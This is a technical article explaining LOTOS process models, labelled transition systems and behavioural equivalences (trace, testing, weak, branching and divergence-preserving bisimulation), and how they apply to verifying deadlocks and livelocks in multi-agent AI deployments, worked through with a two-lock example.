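# Verifying interacting learned agents with LOTOS-style process models: what equivalence checking can and cannot establish

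## Learned agents, transition systems and the LOTOS language

LOTOS is a formal language for describing systems whose parts run at the same time and interact. Engineers designed it in the 1980s for computer network protocols. Every LOTOS description has an exact mathematical meaning, so a program can work through all the situations the system can reach, or decide whether two descriptions behave alike. Groups of AI agents that exchange messages and share files are also systems of interacting parts, and they can fail in ways that protocol designers know well, such as overwriting each other's work or waiting for each other forever. But programmers write protocol software line by line, whereas an agent's behaviour comes from training, varies from run to run, and changes whenever its developer updates the model. How much these checks can prove about agents depends on the exact definitions of both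 the agents and the language.

### What a deployment consists of

A learned agent is a program in which a trained model chooses the next action. The model computes a policy $\pi$, which takes the history of the agent's observations and actions, $h = (o_1, a_1, o_2, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$, and gives each possible next action $a$ a probability $\pi(a \mid h)$. The surrounding software then usually samples, drawing one action at random with those probabilities. For example, if the policy gives 0.9 to locking a file and 0.1 to asking a colleague about it, an agent that samples will ask the colleague in one out of ten runs on average, even though the history is the same each time.

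When the model is a language model, the actions are pieces of text. Some are messages to people or other agents. Others are tool calls, which are requests in a fixed format that ordinary software recognises and carries out, such as a database query or an edit to a file. The model receives the history as its context, the input text at each step, which contains instructions, messages, results of earlier tool calls and the agent's own output. When a run exceeds the maximum context length, the software drops or summarises the oldest part, and what is left out can affect the next action. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word-pieces, there are $10^{5000}$ different contexts of a thousand pieces, so it is impossible in practice to write out such a policy as a table.

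A deployment is the agents together with their tools, message channels, shared resources and the software that schedules them. The scheduling software determines which agent acts when. It may give the agents turns in a fixed order, let a coordinating agent assign the work, or run all the agents at once and serve their tool calls as they arrive, so that network delays partly determine the order of events. Apart from the agents' learned policies, all of this is ordinary code. Someone can read the source code of a lock manager or a message queue and say exactly what it will do in each situation, but nobody can yet do the same with the weights of a large language model.

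### Properties, and two ways to check them

A safety property requires that something bad never happens, for example that two agents never hold the same lock at once, or that no agent sends a payment before a person approves it. If a safety property fails, some finite run shows the failure, regardless of what happens after the bad event. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for example that every agent that requests a lock eventually gets it. A finite record of a system that is still running cannot refute this, since the lock might become free at the next step. A counterexample must be either an endless run without the good event or a run that halts before it. One form of endless counterexample is livelock, in which a run continues forever without useful progress, as when two agents keep handing the same task back to each other.

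Exhaustive verification checks every reachable state or run of a model. *Test-of-time award for CADP*, from the Grenoble laboratory Verimag, contrasts it with testing, which can miss rare or convoluted cases that still occur once the system is in use. Statistical verification estimates the probability of a property from sampled runs, with a stated error. These runs can come from the real deployment, including its trained models, whereas an exhaustive search requires a model small enough to search, so someone must first abstract the agent's real behaviour. However, statistical verification can miss rare failures. If a failure occurs independently in one run out of a thousand, a hundred runs will miss it with probability $0.999^{100}$, or about 90%.

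### Labelled transition systems

The object that an exhaustive check searches, for LOTOS and its relatives, is a labelled transition system: a set of states joined by steps, each step carrying the name of an action. Formally it is a quadruple $(Q, L, \to, q_0)$ with

- a set $Q$ of states,
- a set $L$ of action labels,
- a transition relation $\to$, which is a subset of $Q \times L \times Q$,
- an initial state $q_0$ in $Q$.

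The notation $q \xrightarrow{a} q'$ means that the triple $(q, a, q')$ belongs to the transition relation, so in state $q$ the system can perform $a$ and end up in $q'$. A run is a path of such steps from $q_0$, and a state is reachable if some run leads to it. The same label may lead from one state to several others, so the current state and the label do not always determine the next state.

The label $i$ in LOTOS, written $\tau$ in most other notations, marks an internal action, which is a step that a process takes by itself and that no other process can observe or prevent. A deadlock is a state, other than successful termination, from which no step is possible. Course slides from the Max Planck Institute (2008) define it more broadly as any state without outgoing transitions. That definition includes systems that have finished their job, so the user has to separate the finished states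 from the stuck ones.

An observer of a transition system sees only the transitions and their labels. The variables inside a state stay invisible unless the modeller displays them on a transition, as the developers of CADP, the main toolbox for LOTOS, explained in an interview with Huisman and Könighofer (2023), *On The Long-Run Development of Formal Verification Tools*. A check on learned agents can therefore concern the content of a message only if the label carries that content or a classification of it. The definition of a transition system also leaves out probabilities, so a step that the policy takes nine times in ten and a step that it takes once in ten both appear only as possible transitions.

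On a finite transition system, safety and liveness call for different procedures. A checker can find the states from which nothing bad can ever happen by starting with all the states and repeatedly removing any that has a bad step or a step into a removed state, until nothing changes. It can find the states from which something good must happen by starting with an empty set and repeatedly adding any state that has at least one step and whose steps all either are good or lead to states already in the set, again until nothing changes. The first procedure yields the largest set that meets its condition and the second yields the smallest, which is why users of the modal mu-calculus, a logic for stating properties of transition systems, write safety properties with maximal fixed points and liveness properties with minimal ones, a convention that Groote and de Vink (2026) describe in *A Comprehensive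 History of µCRL and mCRL2*. They mix the two to express fairness, for example that the system does not pass over a persistent request forever.

Such formulas can also count. Adapted from an example of Groote and de Vink to a system whose only actions are *take* and *release*, one of them reads

$$\nu X(n := 0).\ [\mathit{take}]\,X(n+1)\ \wedge\ [\mathit{release}]\,(n > 0 \wedge X(n-1)).$$

Here $\nu$ denotes a maximal fixed point, and $[a]\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ holds after every $a$-step. The variable $n$ is the number of takes still open, so the formula is true exactly when every possible release follows a take that is still open.

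### LOTOS and its family

LOTOS stands for Language of Temporal Ordering Specification, but it has no connection with temporal logic. Experts within the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) developed it between 1981 and 1986, chiefly to describe Open Systems Interconnection, a layered architecture for computer networks (Bolognesi and Brinksma, 1987, *Introduction to the ISO Specification Language LOTOS*). Informal descriptions of network protocols could lead two firms to build incompatible equipment. The founding idea of LOTOS was to specify a system by the order in which its observable interactions may occur. ISO (1989) published the language as International Standard 8807 and most recently confirmed it on 3 January 2019. The language has two components, one for processes and one for data. Basic LOTOS, the part without data, is enough to show how processes interact.

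LOTOS draws on two older notations for interacting processes, Robin Milner's Calculus of Communicating Systems (CCS) and Tony Hoare's Communicating Sequential Processes (CSP), which differ in how processes synchronise. Groote and de Vink explain that in CCS an action synchronises with a matching co-action to produce an internal action, so a third process cannot take part. In CSP, processes that share an action name must perform that action together. LOTOS synchronises processes much as CSP does, except that the modeller lists the shared actions explicitly, and it treats the internal action much as CCS does.

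*From LOTOS to LNT* (Garavel, Lang and Serwe, 2017) traces the later history of LOTOS. A second international standard, E-LOTOS, appeared in 2001 and had little effect in practice. A simplified dialect, LOTOS NT, led to LNT, the descendant now in use. LNT looks much more like an ordinary programming language, with assignments, loops and if-statements, but a translator turns it into LOTOS, from which CADP generates the transition system. CADP also accepts LOTOS directly. Its developers, at the French research institute INRIA in Grenoble, told Huisman and Könighofer in 2023 that it comprised 50 tools and that they had granted more than 15,000 licences. CADP supports model checking, which tests a transition system against a formula, and equivalence checking, which compares two transition systems under an exact definition of sameness.

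In *Guidelines for Producing Concise LNT Models*, Garavel (2026) modelled the protocol by which the nodes of the Algorand blockchain agree on the next block. His shortest version takes 250 lines and has 20,905 states for four honest nodes and 35,059 for two honest and two malicious ones. Earlier versions contained deadlocks, and CADP produced the shortest sequence of events leading to each. Garavel also varied the number of honest nodes and the number of votes needed for a decision. The protocol behaved normally when there were at least as many honest nodes as votes needed. When there were fewer, the malicious nodes' attack worked, and the network rejected every block that carried the bit one. The result covers only this attack, which the modeller wrote into the model. This limitation is much more serious for learned agents, which misbehave in ways that nobody specified in advance.

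mCRL2, from Eindhoven, is the closest relative of LOTOS still in active use. Its ancestor µCRL came out of a European project that ran from 1989 to 1992 to create a common language into which LOTOS and its competitors could all be translated. That language became so complicated that nobody ever finished a translator or a tool for it, and µCRL was the minimal version that survived. In mCRL2 a modeller can also attach probabilities to choices, though Groote and de Vink say that many fundamental questions remain about how these interact with choices that have no probabilities attached. Sampled agents deployed under an unpredictable scheduler involve both kinds of choice.

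### The operators

LOTOS processes interact at named points called gates. In basic LOTOS, the gate's name is the action's label. Interactions are instantaneous and symmetrical, so all participants perform the action together, with no sender or receiver. A process offers an action when it is ready to take part in it. Bolognesi and Brinksma compare a process to a keyboard on which, at any moment, some keys are free and others are locked. They compare two interacting processes to two keyboards with metal bars joining certain pairs of keys. A joined pair can be pressed only if both keys are free.

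The meaning of an expression comes from rules that derive its steps from the steps of its components. Below, $g$ stands for a gate, $\mu$ for a gate or the internal action, $\delta$ for a reserved action that signals successful termination, and $x$ for any of these.

**Stop and action prefix.** The process `stop` has no rule, so it has no steps. The expression `μ; B` performs $\mu$ and continues as $B$:

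$$\mu; B \xrightarrow{\mu} B.$$

**Choice.** If $B_1 \xrightarrow{x} B_1'$, then $B_1\,[]\,B_2 \xrightarrow{x} B_1'$, and the same holds with the roles exchanged. A choice can take any first step that either side can take, and that step discards the other side.

Repetition needs no operator of its own. A process definition gives an expression a name and a list of gates, and the expression may mention its own name again. A lock that two agents can use is

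```
process Lock [takeA, freeA, takeB, freeB] :=
     takeA; freeA; Lock [takeA, freeA, takeB, freeB]
  [] takeB; freeB; Lock [takeA, freeA, takeB, freeB]
endproc
```

After `takeA` the only action on offer is `freeA`, and this is all that it means for agent A to hold the lock.

In the parallel composition `B1 |[g1, ..., gn]| B2`, the processes `B1` and `B2` share the gates in the set $G = \{g_1, \ldots, g_n\}$.

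- If $B_1 \xrightarrow{\mu} B_1'$ and $\mu$ is not in $G$, then $B_1\,|[G]|\,B_2 \xrightarrow{\mu} B_1'\,|[G]|\,B_2$. The same goes for a step of $B_2$ alone.
- If $B_1 \xrightarrow{x} B_1'$ and $B_2 \xrightarrow{x} B_2'$, where $x$ is in $G$ or is $\delta$, then $B_1\,|[G]|\,B_2 \xrightarrow{x} B_1'\,|[G]|\,B_2'$.

A process waits at a shared gate until its partner offers the same action. The internal action can never be on the list of shared gates, so no partner can block it. A joint step keeps its label, so more than two processes can share a gate. Bolognesi and Brinksma use this to build specifications from constraints. The expression `a; c; stop |[c]| b; c; stop` combines the constraints "a before c" and "b before c", and its steps are exactly those of `a; b; c; stop [] b; a; c; stop`. Similarly, a process `approve; pay; stop` that shares the gate `pay` with an agent blocks the payment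 until the approval has happened, whatever else the agent does.

When the gate list is empty, the operator becomes `|||`, pure interleaving, and neither side waits for the other except to terminate. If one side is ready for $b_1$ and the other for $b_2$, the combined process can do them in either order, but LOTOS does not allow both to happen at the same instant. When the list contains every gate, the operator becomes `||`, full synchronisation.

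The hiding expression `hide g1, ..., gn in B` has the same steps as $B$, except that each step at a listed gate carries the label $i$. Processes outside the expression cannot join or observe those steps. A modeller uses hiding to make a channel between two agents private and examine only how the pair interacts with the rest of the system.

**Enabling.** The process `exit` terminates successfully through the transition $\mathit{exit} \xrightarrow{\delta} \mathit{stop}$. The expression `B1 >> B2` runs $B_1$, then starts $B_2$ if $B_1$ terminates successfully.

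- If $B_1 \xrightarrow{\mu} B_1'$, then $B_1 \gg B_2 \xrightarrow{\mu} B_1' \gg B_2$.
- If $B_1 \xrightarrow{\delta} B_1'$, then $B_1 \gg B_2 \xrightarrow{i} B_2$.

Under the second rule for parallel composition, parallel processes can only terminate together. Hence `(a; b; exit ||| a; c; stop) >> Next` never reaches `Next`, because the right-hand process stops without exiting. A pipeline of agents has the same structure when one worker stops without signalling that it has finished.

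**Disabling.** In `B1 [> B2` the second process can interrupt the first at any moment until the first has terminated.

- If $B_1 \xrightarrow{\mu} B_1'$, then $B_1\,[>\,B_2 \xrightarrow{\mu} B_1'\,[>\,B_2$.
- If $B_1 \xrightarrow{\delta} B_1'$, then $B_1\,[>\,B_2 \xrightarrow{\delta} B_1'$.
- If $B_2 \xrightarrow{x} B_2'$, then $B_1\,[>\,B_2 \xrightarrow{x} B_2'$.

The designers of LOTOS intended the disabling operator to model disconnections, which can interrupt a network session at any point. It can also model a human operator's power to shut an agent down.

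### Who settles a choice

The rule for choice does not mention who chooses, and the answer depends on what comes first on each side. Take an agent that can use either of two locks, at a moment when only lock S is free. For this one moment `takeS; stop` can represent the locks, with both gates shared. If the agent is

```
takeR; P [] takeS; Q
```

the rules allow exactly one step, `takeS`, since the surroundings do not offer `takeR`. The agent gets the free lock every time. This is an external choice, one that the surroundings settle by what they offer. Now put an internal action in front of each side:

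```
i; takeR; P [] i; takeS; Q
```

Nothing outside the agent can prevent either $i$. After the first $i$, the agent becomes `takeR; P` while its partner offers only `takeS`, so neither can take a step. An internal choice, which the process makes alone, has led to a deadlock that the external choice could not reach.

The tutorial's example is a vending machine. After a coin it offers candy in two drawers, and a small devil inside may empty one of them before the customer pulls it. With the devil's drawer hidden, the customer faces

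```
coin; (candy; System [] i; System)
```

where the $i$ is the devil's move. Bolognesi and Brinksma warn against deleting it on the grounds that nobody sees it. Without the $i$, the expression describes a machine at which the customer may choose between taking the candy and inserting another coin. With it, the candy may simply vanish. A choice can also escape the surroundings without any internal action, when both sides begin with the same gate: after the `a` in `a; b; stop [] a; c; stop`, the observer has no influence on whether `b` or `c` comes next.

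For a language model that samples its tool calls, the internal version is usually the faithful one. The software draws "take R" from the distribution and sends the call without first checking whether R is free. A modeller who writes the external version inadvertently lets the agent check which actions are available before choosing, so a proof about that model may miss deadlocks in the real system. The external version fits deployments where the scheduling software first removes unavailable actions from the agent's menu.

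### Two agents and two locks

Two agents, A and B, each need two locks, R and S, to do a piece of work, such as moving data between two files. Each agent takes one lock, then the other, releases them in reverse order, and starts again. Both agents share one definition, and the locks follow the definition of `Lock` above.

```
process Agent [take1, take2, free2, free1] :=
  take1; take2; free2; free1; Agent [take1, take2, free2, free1]
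endproc
```

In the first system A begins with R and B begins with S:

```
(     Agent [A_takes_R, A_takes_S, A_frees_S, A_frees_R]
  ||| Agent [B_takes_S, B_takes_R, B_frees_R, B_frees_S] )
||
(     Lock [A_takes_R, A_frees_R, B_takes_R, B_frees_R]
  ||| Lock [A_takes_S, A_frees_S, B_takes_S, B_frees_S] )
```

Each step is taken jointly by one agent and one lock, so agents never interact directly with each other, and neither do locks. Each agent has four positions in its cycle, which gives 16 combinations for the pair, and the agents' positions determine those of the locks. The lock processes exclude the five combinations in which both agents would hold the same lock at once. Of the remaining 11, one is unreachable. In it, each agent has made its first release and still holds one lock, but just before the later of those releases, one agent would have held both locks while the other held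 one of them. That leaves ten reachable states.

| State | A | B | Possible steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | holds nothing | holds nothing | A takes R (to 2), B takes S (to 5) |
| 2 | holds R, needs S | holds nothing | A takes S (to 3), B takes S (to 8) |
| 3 | holds R and S | holds nothing | A frees S (to 4) |
| 4 | holds R, about to free it | holds nothing | A frees R (to 1), B takes S (to 10) |
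| 5 | holds nothing | holds S, needs R | B takes R (to 6), A takes R (to 8) |
| 6 | holds nothing | holds S and R | B frees R (to 7) |
| 7 | holds nothing | holds S, about to free it | B frees S (to 1), A takes R (to 9) |
| 8 | holds R, needs S | holds S, needs R | none |
| 9 | holds R, needs S | holds S, about to free it | B frees S (to 2) |
| 10 | holds R, about to free it | holds S, needs R | A frees R (to 5) |

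State 8 is the only deadlock. The two agents can reach it from the start by taking one step each, in either order. States 9 and 10 look similar but are harmless, because in each of them one agent is leaving and needs nothing more. The table contains no probabilities, so it cannot show how often real agents would reach state 8.

The second system differs in one line. B now begins with R as well:

```
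  ||| Agent [B_takes_R, B_takes_S, B_frees_S, B_frees_R] )
```

Seven states are reachable. In one, neither agent holds anything. In three, A is inside its cycle while B holds nothing: A holds R and needs S, holds both, or holds R and is about to release it. The last three are the same with A and B swapped. None is a deadlock, because an agent takes S only while it holds R, so S is always free when the agent holding R needs it.

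A liveness property such as "A eventually takes R" can still fail here. From the first state, B can take R, take S, free both and return to the start, and nothing in the model stops it from repeating this forever while A waits. The liveness procedure therefore never adds the first state to its list. Ruling out such a run requires an assumption about the scheduler, for instance that it serves waiting requests in order of arrival. The scheduler is ordinary code, so somebody can check whether the assumption is true.

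The disabling operator `[>` shows how much the second system relies on agents finishing what they start. Replacing A with `(Agent [...] [> halt; stop)` lets someone shut A down. The composition must then list the eight lock gates by name instead of using `||`, which would require a lock to take part in `halt` and so prevent it from ever happening. The model grows from 7 reachable states to 13, and two of the new states are deadlocks. A has stopped while holding R in one and while holding both locks in the other. In both, B waits for R, which no remaining process can release. B would be stuck in the same way if A forgot about its lock after the software trimmed its context, even if nobody shut A down.

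## Behavioural equivalences: when two processes count as the same

The two-lock systems are small enough to inspect state by state. For a larger system, a designer can write a second, much simpler process that describes only the wanted behaviour, and use a program to check whether the two behave the same. Bolognesi and Brinksma call the simpler description the specification and the more detailed one the implementation. "Behave the same" has several exact meanings, which differ in how much an observer can notice, and a designer who uses the wrong one can approve a system that deadlocks.

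### Traces and refusals

Write $P \stackrel{s}{\Rightarrow} P'$ if $P$ can perform the visible actions in the string $s$, in that order, and become $P'$, with any number of internal actions before, between and after them. The string $s$ is then a trace of $P$. Two processes are trace equivalent if they have the same set of traces. The standard example of what this leaves out is the pair

```
P1 := a; (b; stop [] c; stop)
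P2 := a; b; stop [] a; c; stop
```

P1 and P2 have the same traces: the empty trace, $a$, $ab$ and $ac$. In P1 the environment chooses whether $b$ or $c$ follows $a$, but in P2 it has no influence on that choice. With a partner that offers only `a; b; stop`, P1 always reaches $b$, but P2 may deadlock after $a$.

Trace equivalence preserves safety properties of visible actions. If no trace of the specification contains a payment before an approval, no trace of an equivalent implementation does either. Larsen, Schilling and Srba's *Simulation Relations and Applications in Formal Methods* states a stronger result, that two states are trace equivalent exactly when they satisfy the same formulas of linear temporal logic, a language for properties of single runs. But those formulas normally describe endless runs, so the result does not guarantee that an equivalent system won't halt early.

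Testing equivalence also compares what a process can refuse. A pair $(s, A)$, where $A$ is a set of visible actions, is a failure of $P$ if $P \stackrel{s}{\Rightarrow} P'$ for some $P'$ that can perform no action in $A$, even after further internal steps. Two processes are testing equivalent if they have the same failures. When $A$ is empty, the failures are just the traces, so testing equivalence implies trace equivalence. P2 has the failure $(a, \{b\})$ and P1 does not, so they are not testing equivalent. A process that can deadlock after $s$ can refuse every action, so an implementation with a new deadlock has a failure that its specification lacks.

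LOTOS users also have a one-sided version, which Bolognesi and Brinksma write as `B red S`, for "B reduces S". It holds if B can perform only what S can perform and refuse only what S can refuse. This suits a specification that allows several options, since an implementation may provide just one of them.

### Strong bisimulation

Bisimulation compares processes state by state. A relation $R$ between states is a strong bisimulation if, whenever $p\,R\,q$,

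- for every step $p \xrightarrow{a} p'$ there is a step $q \xrightarrow{a} q'$ with $p'\,R\,q'$,
- for every step $q \xrightarrow{a} q'$ there is a step $p \xrightarrow{a} p'$ with $p'\,R\,q'$.

Two processes are strongly bisimilar if some strong bisimulation contains the pair of their initial states. The internal action counts like any other label. Larsen and colleagues describe the definition as a game, with a token on the current state of each process. In every round, an attacker moves either token along a step, and a defender must move the other token along a step with the same label. The processes are bisimilar if the defender can always reply.

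The attacker can win even when no test separates the processes. Bolognesi and Brinksma give an example with two processes. The first, B1, is `a; (a; a; stop [] a; stop)`, which settles at its second step whether a third will be possible. The other process, B2, settles this at its first step, and its definition is `a; a; a; stop [] a; a; stop`.

Both processes always accept two $a$'s and may or may not accept a third, so they are testing equivalent. In the game, the attacker first moves in B2 to `a; stop`. The defender's only reply in B1 is to move to `a; a; stop [] a; stop`. The attacker switches to B1 and moves to `a; stop`, which forces the defender in B2 to move to `stop`. The attacker then makes another $a$-step in B1, which the defender cannot match.

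Bisimulation can reject an implementation that no experiment could distinguish from its specification, which is an argument against using it. But a positive result establishes more, because bisimilar processes are also testing and trace equivalent. They also satisfy the same formulas of CTL\*, a logic that can describe how runs branch, as in "at every point it is still possible to shut the agent down". Checking bisimulation also takes far less computation.

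If only the first of the two conditions holds, $R$ is a simulation, and $q$ can imitate everything $p$ does. Simulation is enough for safety, but Larsen and colleagues point out that any specification simulates a process that does nothing, so an agent that refuses every task would pass. One remedy is a modal transition system, in which the designer marks some steps of the specification as required and others as optional. In their example, a vending machine must accept a coin and then offer coffee, but may also offer tea.

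### Internal steps, and the livelock that weak bisimulation misses

Specifications rarely mention every internal step of an implementation, so strong bisimulation is usually too strict for comparing the two. Weak bisimulation, also called observational equivalence, replaces single steps with visible strings. If $p\,R\,q$ and $p \stackrel{s}{\Rightarrow} p'$, then there must be a $q'$ with $q \stackrel{s}{\Rightarrow} q'$ and $p'\,R\,q'$, and the same in the other direction. Three of the laws that Bolognesi and Brinksma list show what this allows:

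```
a; i; B                =  a; B
B [] i; B              =  i; B
a; (B [] i; C) [] a; C =  a; (B [] i; C)
```

They use the first two to prove that a box which waits for three inputs before producing its output is equivalent to a chain of two boxes that each wait for two, once the link between them is hidden.

A process that can reply with zero steps can hide an endless computation. Consider

```
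Poll := i; Poll [] answer; stop
```

Poll is weakly bisimilar to `answer; stop`. When Poll performs its internal action, `answer; stop` stays where it is, and the two states still match. But Poll can loop on that action forever without answering, which `answer; stop` cannot do. The earlier livelock, in which two agents hand a task back and forth, becomes such a loop once the modeller hides the channel between them. In the extreme case, `Loop := i; Loop` is weakly bisimilar to `stop`. Testing equivalence as defined above also fails to distinguish Poll from `answer; stop`, since it counts Poll as able to answer at all times. Weak bisimulation in effect assumes that a process will not stay in an internal loop forever if it can leave. This assumption is often acceptable for a protocol that resends lost messages, but the check does not establish that it holds.

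Branching bisimulation is stricter about the states a process passes through. It requires a symmetric relation $R$ such that, whenever $p\,R\,q$ and $p \xrightarrow{a} p'$, either $a$ is internal and $p'\,R\,q$, or $q$ can make internal steps to some $q'$ and then a step $q' \xrightarrow{a} q''$, with $p\,R\,q'$ and $p'\,R\,q''$. The third law above fails under this definition. With `b; stop` for B and `c; stop` for C, the left side can perform $a$ and arrive directly at a state where only $c$ is possible. On the right, the $a$-step leads to a state that still offers $b$. Weak bisimulation lets the right side match the left by taking an internal step after $a$ to reach `c; stop`, which branching bisimulation does not allow.

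Plain branching bisimulation still relates Poll to `answer; stop`. Adding a condition on divergence (an infinite sequence of internal steps) separates them. Luttik (2020), in *Divergence-Preserving Branching Bisimilarity*, requires that if $p$ starts an infinite internal run and $q$ matches every state on it, then $q$ can take one or more internal steps to a state that matches some state on the run. The process `answer; stop` has no internal step, so it no longer matches Poll. *Branching Bisimilarity with Explicit Divergence* (2008) shows that several formulations of this condition all give the same equivalence.

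The version with this condition preserves every property in CTL\* without the "next step" operator, which is excluded because hidden steps should not count. It also distinguishes deadlock from livelock. An earlier variant did not, and Luttik explains why that causes problems when a process runs in parallel with others. If `Loop` runs alongside a process that is ready to perform $a$, there is a run in which `Loop` takes every turn and $a$ never happens, although it remains possible throughout; with `stop` in place of `Loop`, there is no such run. Among the equivalences that preserve all these logical properties and still hold under parallel composition, the divergence-preserving one makes the fewest distinctions.

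### The two-lock systems against one specification

In the two-lock example, an agent can start its real work once it has its second lock. Rename agent A's second acquisition `startA` and agent B's `startB`, and hide every other action. Both versions of the system then have only two visible actions, and a reasonable specification is

```
Spec := i; startA; Spec [] i; startB; Spec
```

Without the internal actions, Spec would let the environment decide which agent starts next. In the real systems, the agents' race for the locks decides this, and once A has won, B cannot start before A does.

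In the first version, A takes R first and B takes S first. From the initial state, either agent can complete its cycle alone, so the system can produce any sequence of `startA` and `startB`. Spec can too, so the two are trace equivalent, and the system would pass a check that compares only traces.

The system is not testing equivalent to Spec. After two internal steps, A taking R and B taking S, the system is in state 8 of the earlier table and refuses both visible actions. The pair of the empty trace and the set $\{\mathit{startA}, \mathit{startB}\}$ is therefore a failure of the system but not of Spec, which can refuse one of the two actions but never both. The system and Spec are not weakly bisimilar either, because state 8 would have to match a state that Spec can reach by internal steps alone, and a visible action is possible from each of those states.

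In the second version both agents take R first. The following relation between its seven states and the three states of Spec is a weak bisimulation:

| State of the system | Matching state of Spec |
|---|---|
| neither agent holds a lock | Spec |
| an agent holds both locks, or is about to free R | Spec |
| A holds R and needs S | startA; Spec |
| B holds R and needs S | startB; Spec |

Spec stays in the same state when the winner releases its locks, and performs the corresponding internal action when an agent takes R. The relation also meets the conditions for branching bisimulation, and the system has no loop of internal actions, so the equivalence also holds in its divergence-preserving form.

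A system proved equivalent to its specification shares the specification's properties, including its weaknesses. Spec can choose B every time, so neither Spec nor the system guarantees that A ever starts. The one-sided relation `red` is more lenient. A system that only ever performs `startA` reduces Spec, because Spec can also refuse `startB` after any number of `startA` actions. That system is not weakly bisimilar to Spec, because it can never perform `startB`.

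### Partition refinement and what it costs

Programs decide bisimilarity by partition refinement. They start with all the states of both processes in one block and split blocks until no further split is needed. For strong bisimulation, a program splits a block if, for some label $a$ and some block $C$, some states in the block have an $a$-step into $C$ and others do not. For branching bisimulation, the program also counts an $a$-step that a state can reach by internal steps within its own block. If the two initial states end up in the same block, the processes are equivalent.

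The procedure for branching bisimulation runs as follows on the first two-lock version. The numbers come from the earlier state table. S is the initial state of Spec, and SA and SB are the states in which Spec is about to perform `startA` and `startB` respectively.

| Question | Block before | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it reach `startA`? | all 13 states | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 9, S, SA | 5, 8, 10, SB |
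| Can it reach `startB`? | 5, 8, 10, SB | 5, 10, SB | 8 |
| Can it step into {5, 10, SB}? | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 9, S, SA | 1, 3, 4, 6, 7, S | 2, 9, SA |
| Can it step into {8}? | 5, 10, SB | 5, 10 | SB |
| Can it step into {8}? | 2, 9, SA | 2, 9 | SA |
| Can it step into {SB}? | 1, 3, 4, 6, 7, S | S | 1, 3, 4, 6, 7 |

States 1 and S have parted, so the system is not equivalent to Spec. The table also yields a smaller model of the system itself. Its ten states fall into four blocks, and merging each block into one state gives

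```
P := i; (startA; P [] i; stop) [] i; (startB; P [] i; stop)
```

In this minimised form, the deadlock is easy to see because an internal action can lead to `stop` after either agent has taken its first lock. For the second version, the procedure stops after two splits, leaving three blocks that each contain exactly one state of Spec.

Let $n$ be the number of states and $m$ the number of transitions. Early refinement algorithms took time proportional to $mn$. *A simpler O(m log n) algorithm for branching bisimilarity* (Jansen, Groote and colleagues, 2019) reduced the time for branching bisimulation to order $m \log n$, the same as for strong bisimulation. When the algorithm splits a block of states, it does work proportional only to the smaller part. Each state in that part is now in a block at most half the size of its previous one, which can happen at most $\log_2 n$ times. With a million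 states and five million transitions, $m \log_2 n$ is about 100 million, while $mn$ is five trillion. *Lowerbounds for Bisimulation by Partition Refinement* (2022) proves that no partition refinement algorithm can do better than order $(n+m)\log n$.

Weak bisimulation takes longer to check than branching bisimulation, because the classic algorithms first work out which states can reach which others by internal steps. Jansen and colleagues quote a bound of $n^2 m \log n + m n^{2.376}$ for one of these algorithms. In practice, users of mCRL2 first minimise the model under branching bisimulation, then run the slower algorithm on the reduced model. This is safe because branching bisimilar states are also weakly bisimilar. The checker itself can contain errors. Jansen and colleagues checked theirs by comparing its output with that of other algorithms on random inputs.

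Trace and testing equivalence are harder to check than bisimulation. Hüttel and Shukla (1996), in *On the Complexity of Deciding Behavioural Equivalences and Preorders*, survey the results for finite systems without internal actions. Checking relations that match single steps, such as simulation and bisimulation, takes polynomial time. Checking relations that refer to whole traces is PSPACE-complete, so known algorithms can need time exponential in the number of states. After a given trace a process may be in any of several states, so the checker must track sets of states, and 20 states have more than a million subsets. The difficulty disappears when both processes are deterministic, meaning that they have no internal steps and each label leads from a state to at most one next state.

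All of this assumes finitely many states, but full LOTOS can describe unbounded queues and counters. *Verification of LOTOS Specifications using Term Rewriting Techniques* (Kirkwood, 1994) notes that weak bisimulation congruence, a slightly stricter form of weak bisimulation, is undecidable for the full language, meaning that no program can settle every case. Modellers therefore normally limit the length of message queues before checking.

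A checker can also avoid building the whole state space. Bergamini, Descoubes and colleagues, in *BISIMULATOR*, describe a tool in CADP that introduces a true-or-false variable $X_{p,q}$ for each pair of states, meaning "$p$ and $q$ are equivalent". For strong bisimulation the equations are

$$X_{p,q} = \bigwedge_{p \xrightarrow{a} p'} \ \bigvee_{q \xrightarrow{a} q'} X_{p',q'} \ \wedge \ \bigwedge_{q \xrightarrow{a} q'} \ \bigvee_{p \xrightarrow{a} p'} X_{p',q'},$$

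and the tool looks for their largest solution. It starts from the initial pair and generates other pairs only as it needs them. If the processes differ, it can often stop early, and it then returns the sequences of steps that lead to the difference. If they are equivalent, it may have to visit everything.

### Adding agents and replacing parts

A state of a composed system is a combination of states of its parts, so in the worst case the parts' state counts multiply. Twenty agents with four positions each have $4^{20}$ combinations, about a trillion. Synchronisation makes many of these unreachable. In the version with a common lock order, only one agent at a time can get past its first acquisition, so $N$ agents have $3N + 1$ reachable states.

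That number depends on the agents having nothing else to do. Suppose each agent performs one private action, `plan`, before it asks for its first lock. An agent outside the locks can now be in two states, and the total becomes

$$2^N + 3N \cdot 2^{N-1}.$$

The first term counts the states in which no agent holds a lock, and the second counts those in which one agent holds a lock. Two agents have 16 states, ten have 16,384 and twenty have 32,505,856. Each additional agent more than doubles the number of states, although the planning has no effect on the locks.

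Simplifying each agent before combining them keeps the state space small. Hiding `plan` turns it into an internal action, which is the only transition out of an agent's first state and leads to its second. The two states are therefore branching bisimilar, so minimisation merges them. Combined, twenty minimised agents and the two locks have $3 \times 20 + 1 = 61$ states instead of 32 million.

Minimising agents before combining them is valid only if the equivalence is a congruence, meaning that replacing a part with an equivalent one always gives an equivalent whole. Weak and branching bisimulation have this property for parallel composition and hiding. A modeller may therefore minimise an agent, put it in parallel with others, hide the channels that no other process needs, and minimise again. A channel must stay visible until every process that uses it has been added.

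Choice is the exception. The processes `a; stop` and `i; a; stop` are weakly bisimilar, and also branching bisimilar. Now give each of them the alternative `b; stop`:

```
a; stop [] b; stop
i; a; stop [] b; stop
```

The first always lets the environment choose $b$, but the second can perform its internal action and withdraw $b$ before the environment chooses it, so the two are no longer equivalent. The right-hand side of the disabling operator `[>` has the same problem, because a first internal step there also discards the other process. The solution is a stricter rule for the first step. For branching bisimulation, Luttik gives this rule as the root condition, which requires each process to match the other's first step with a single step that has the same label. The similar fix for weak bisimulation is called observation congruence. Agents that only run in parallel with the rest of a deployment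 do not need the stricter rule.

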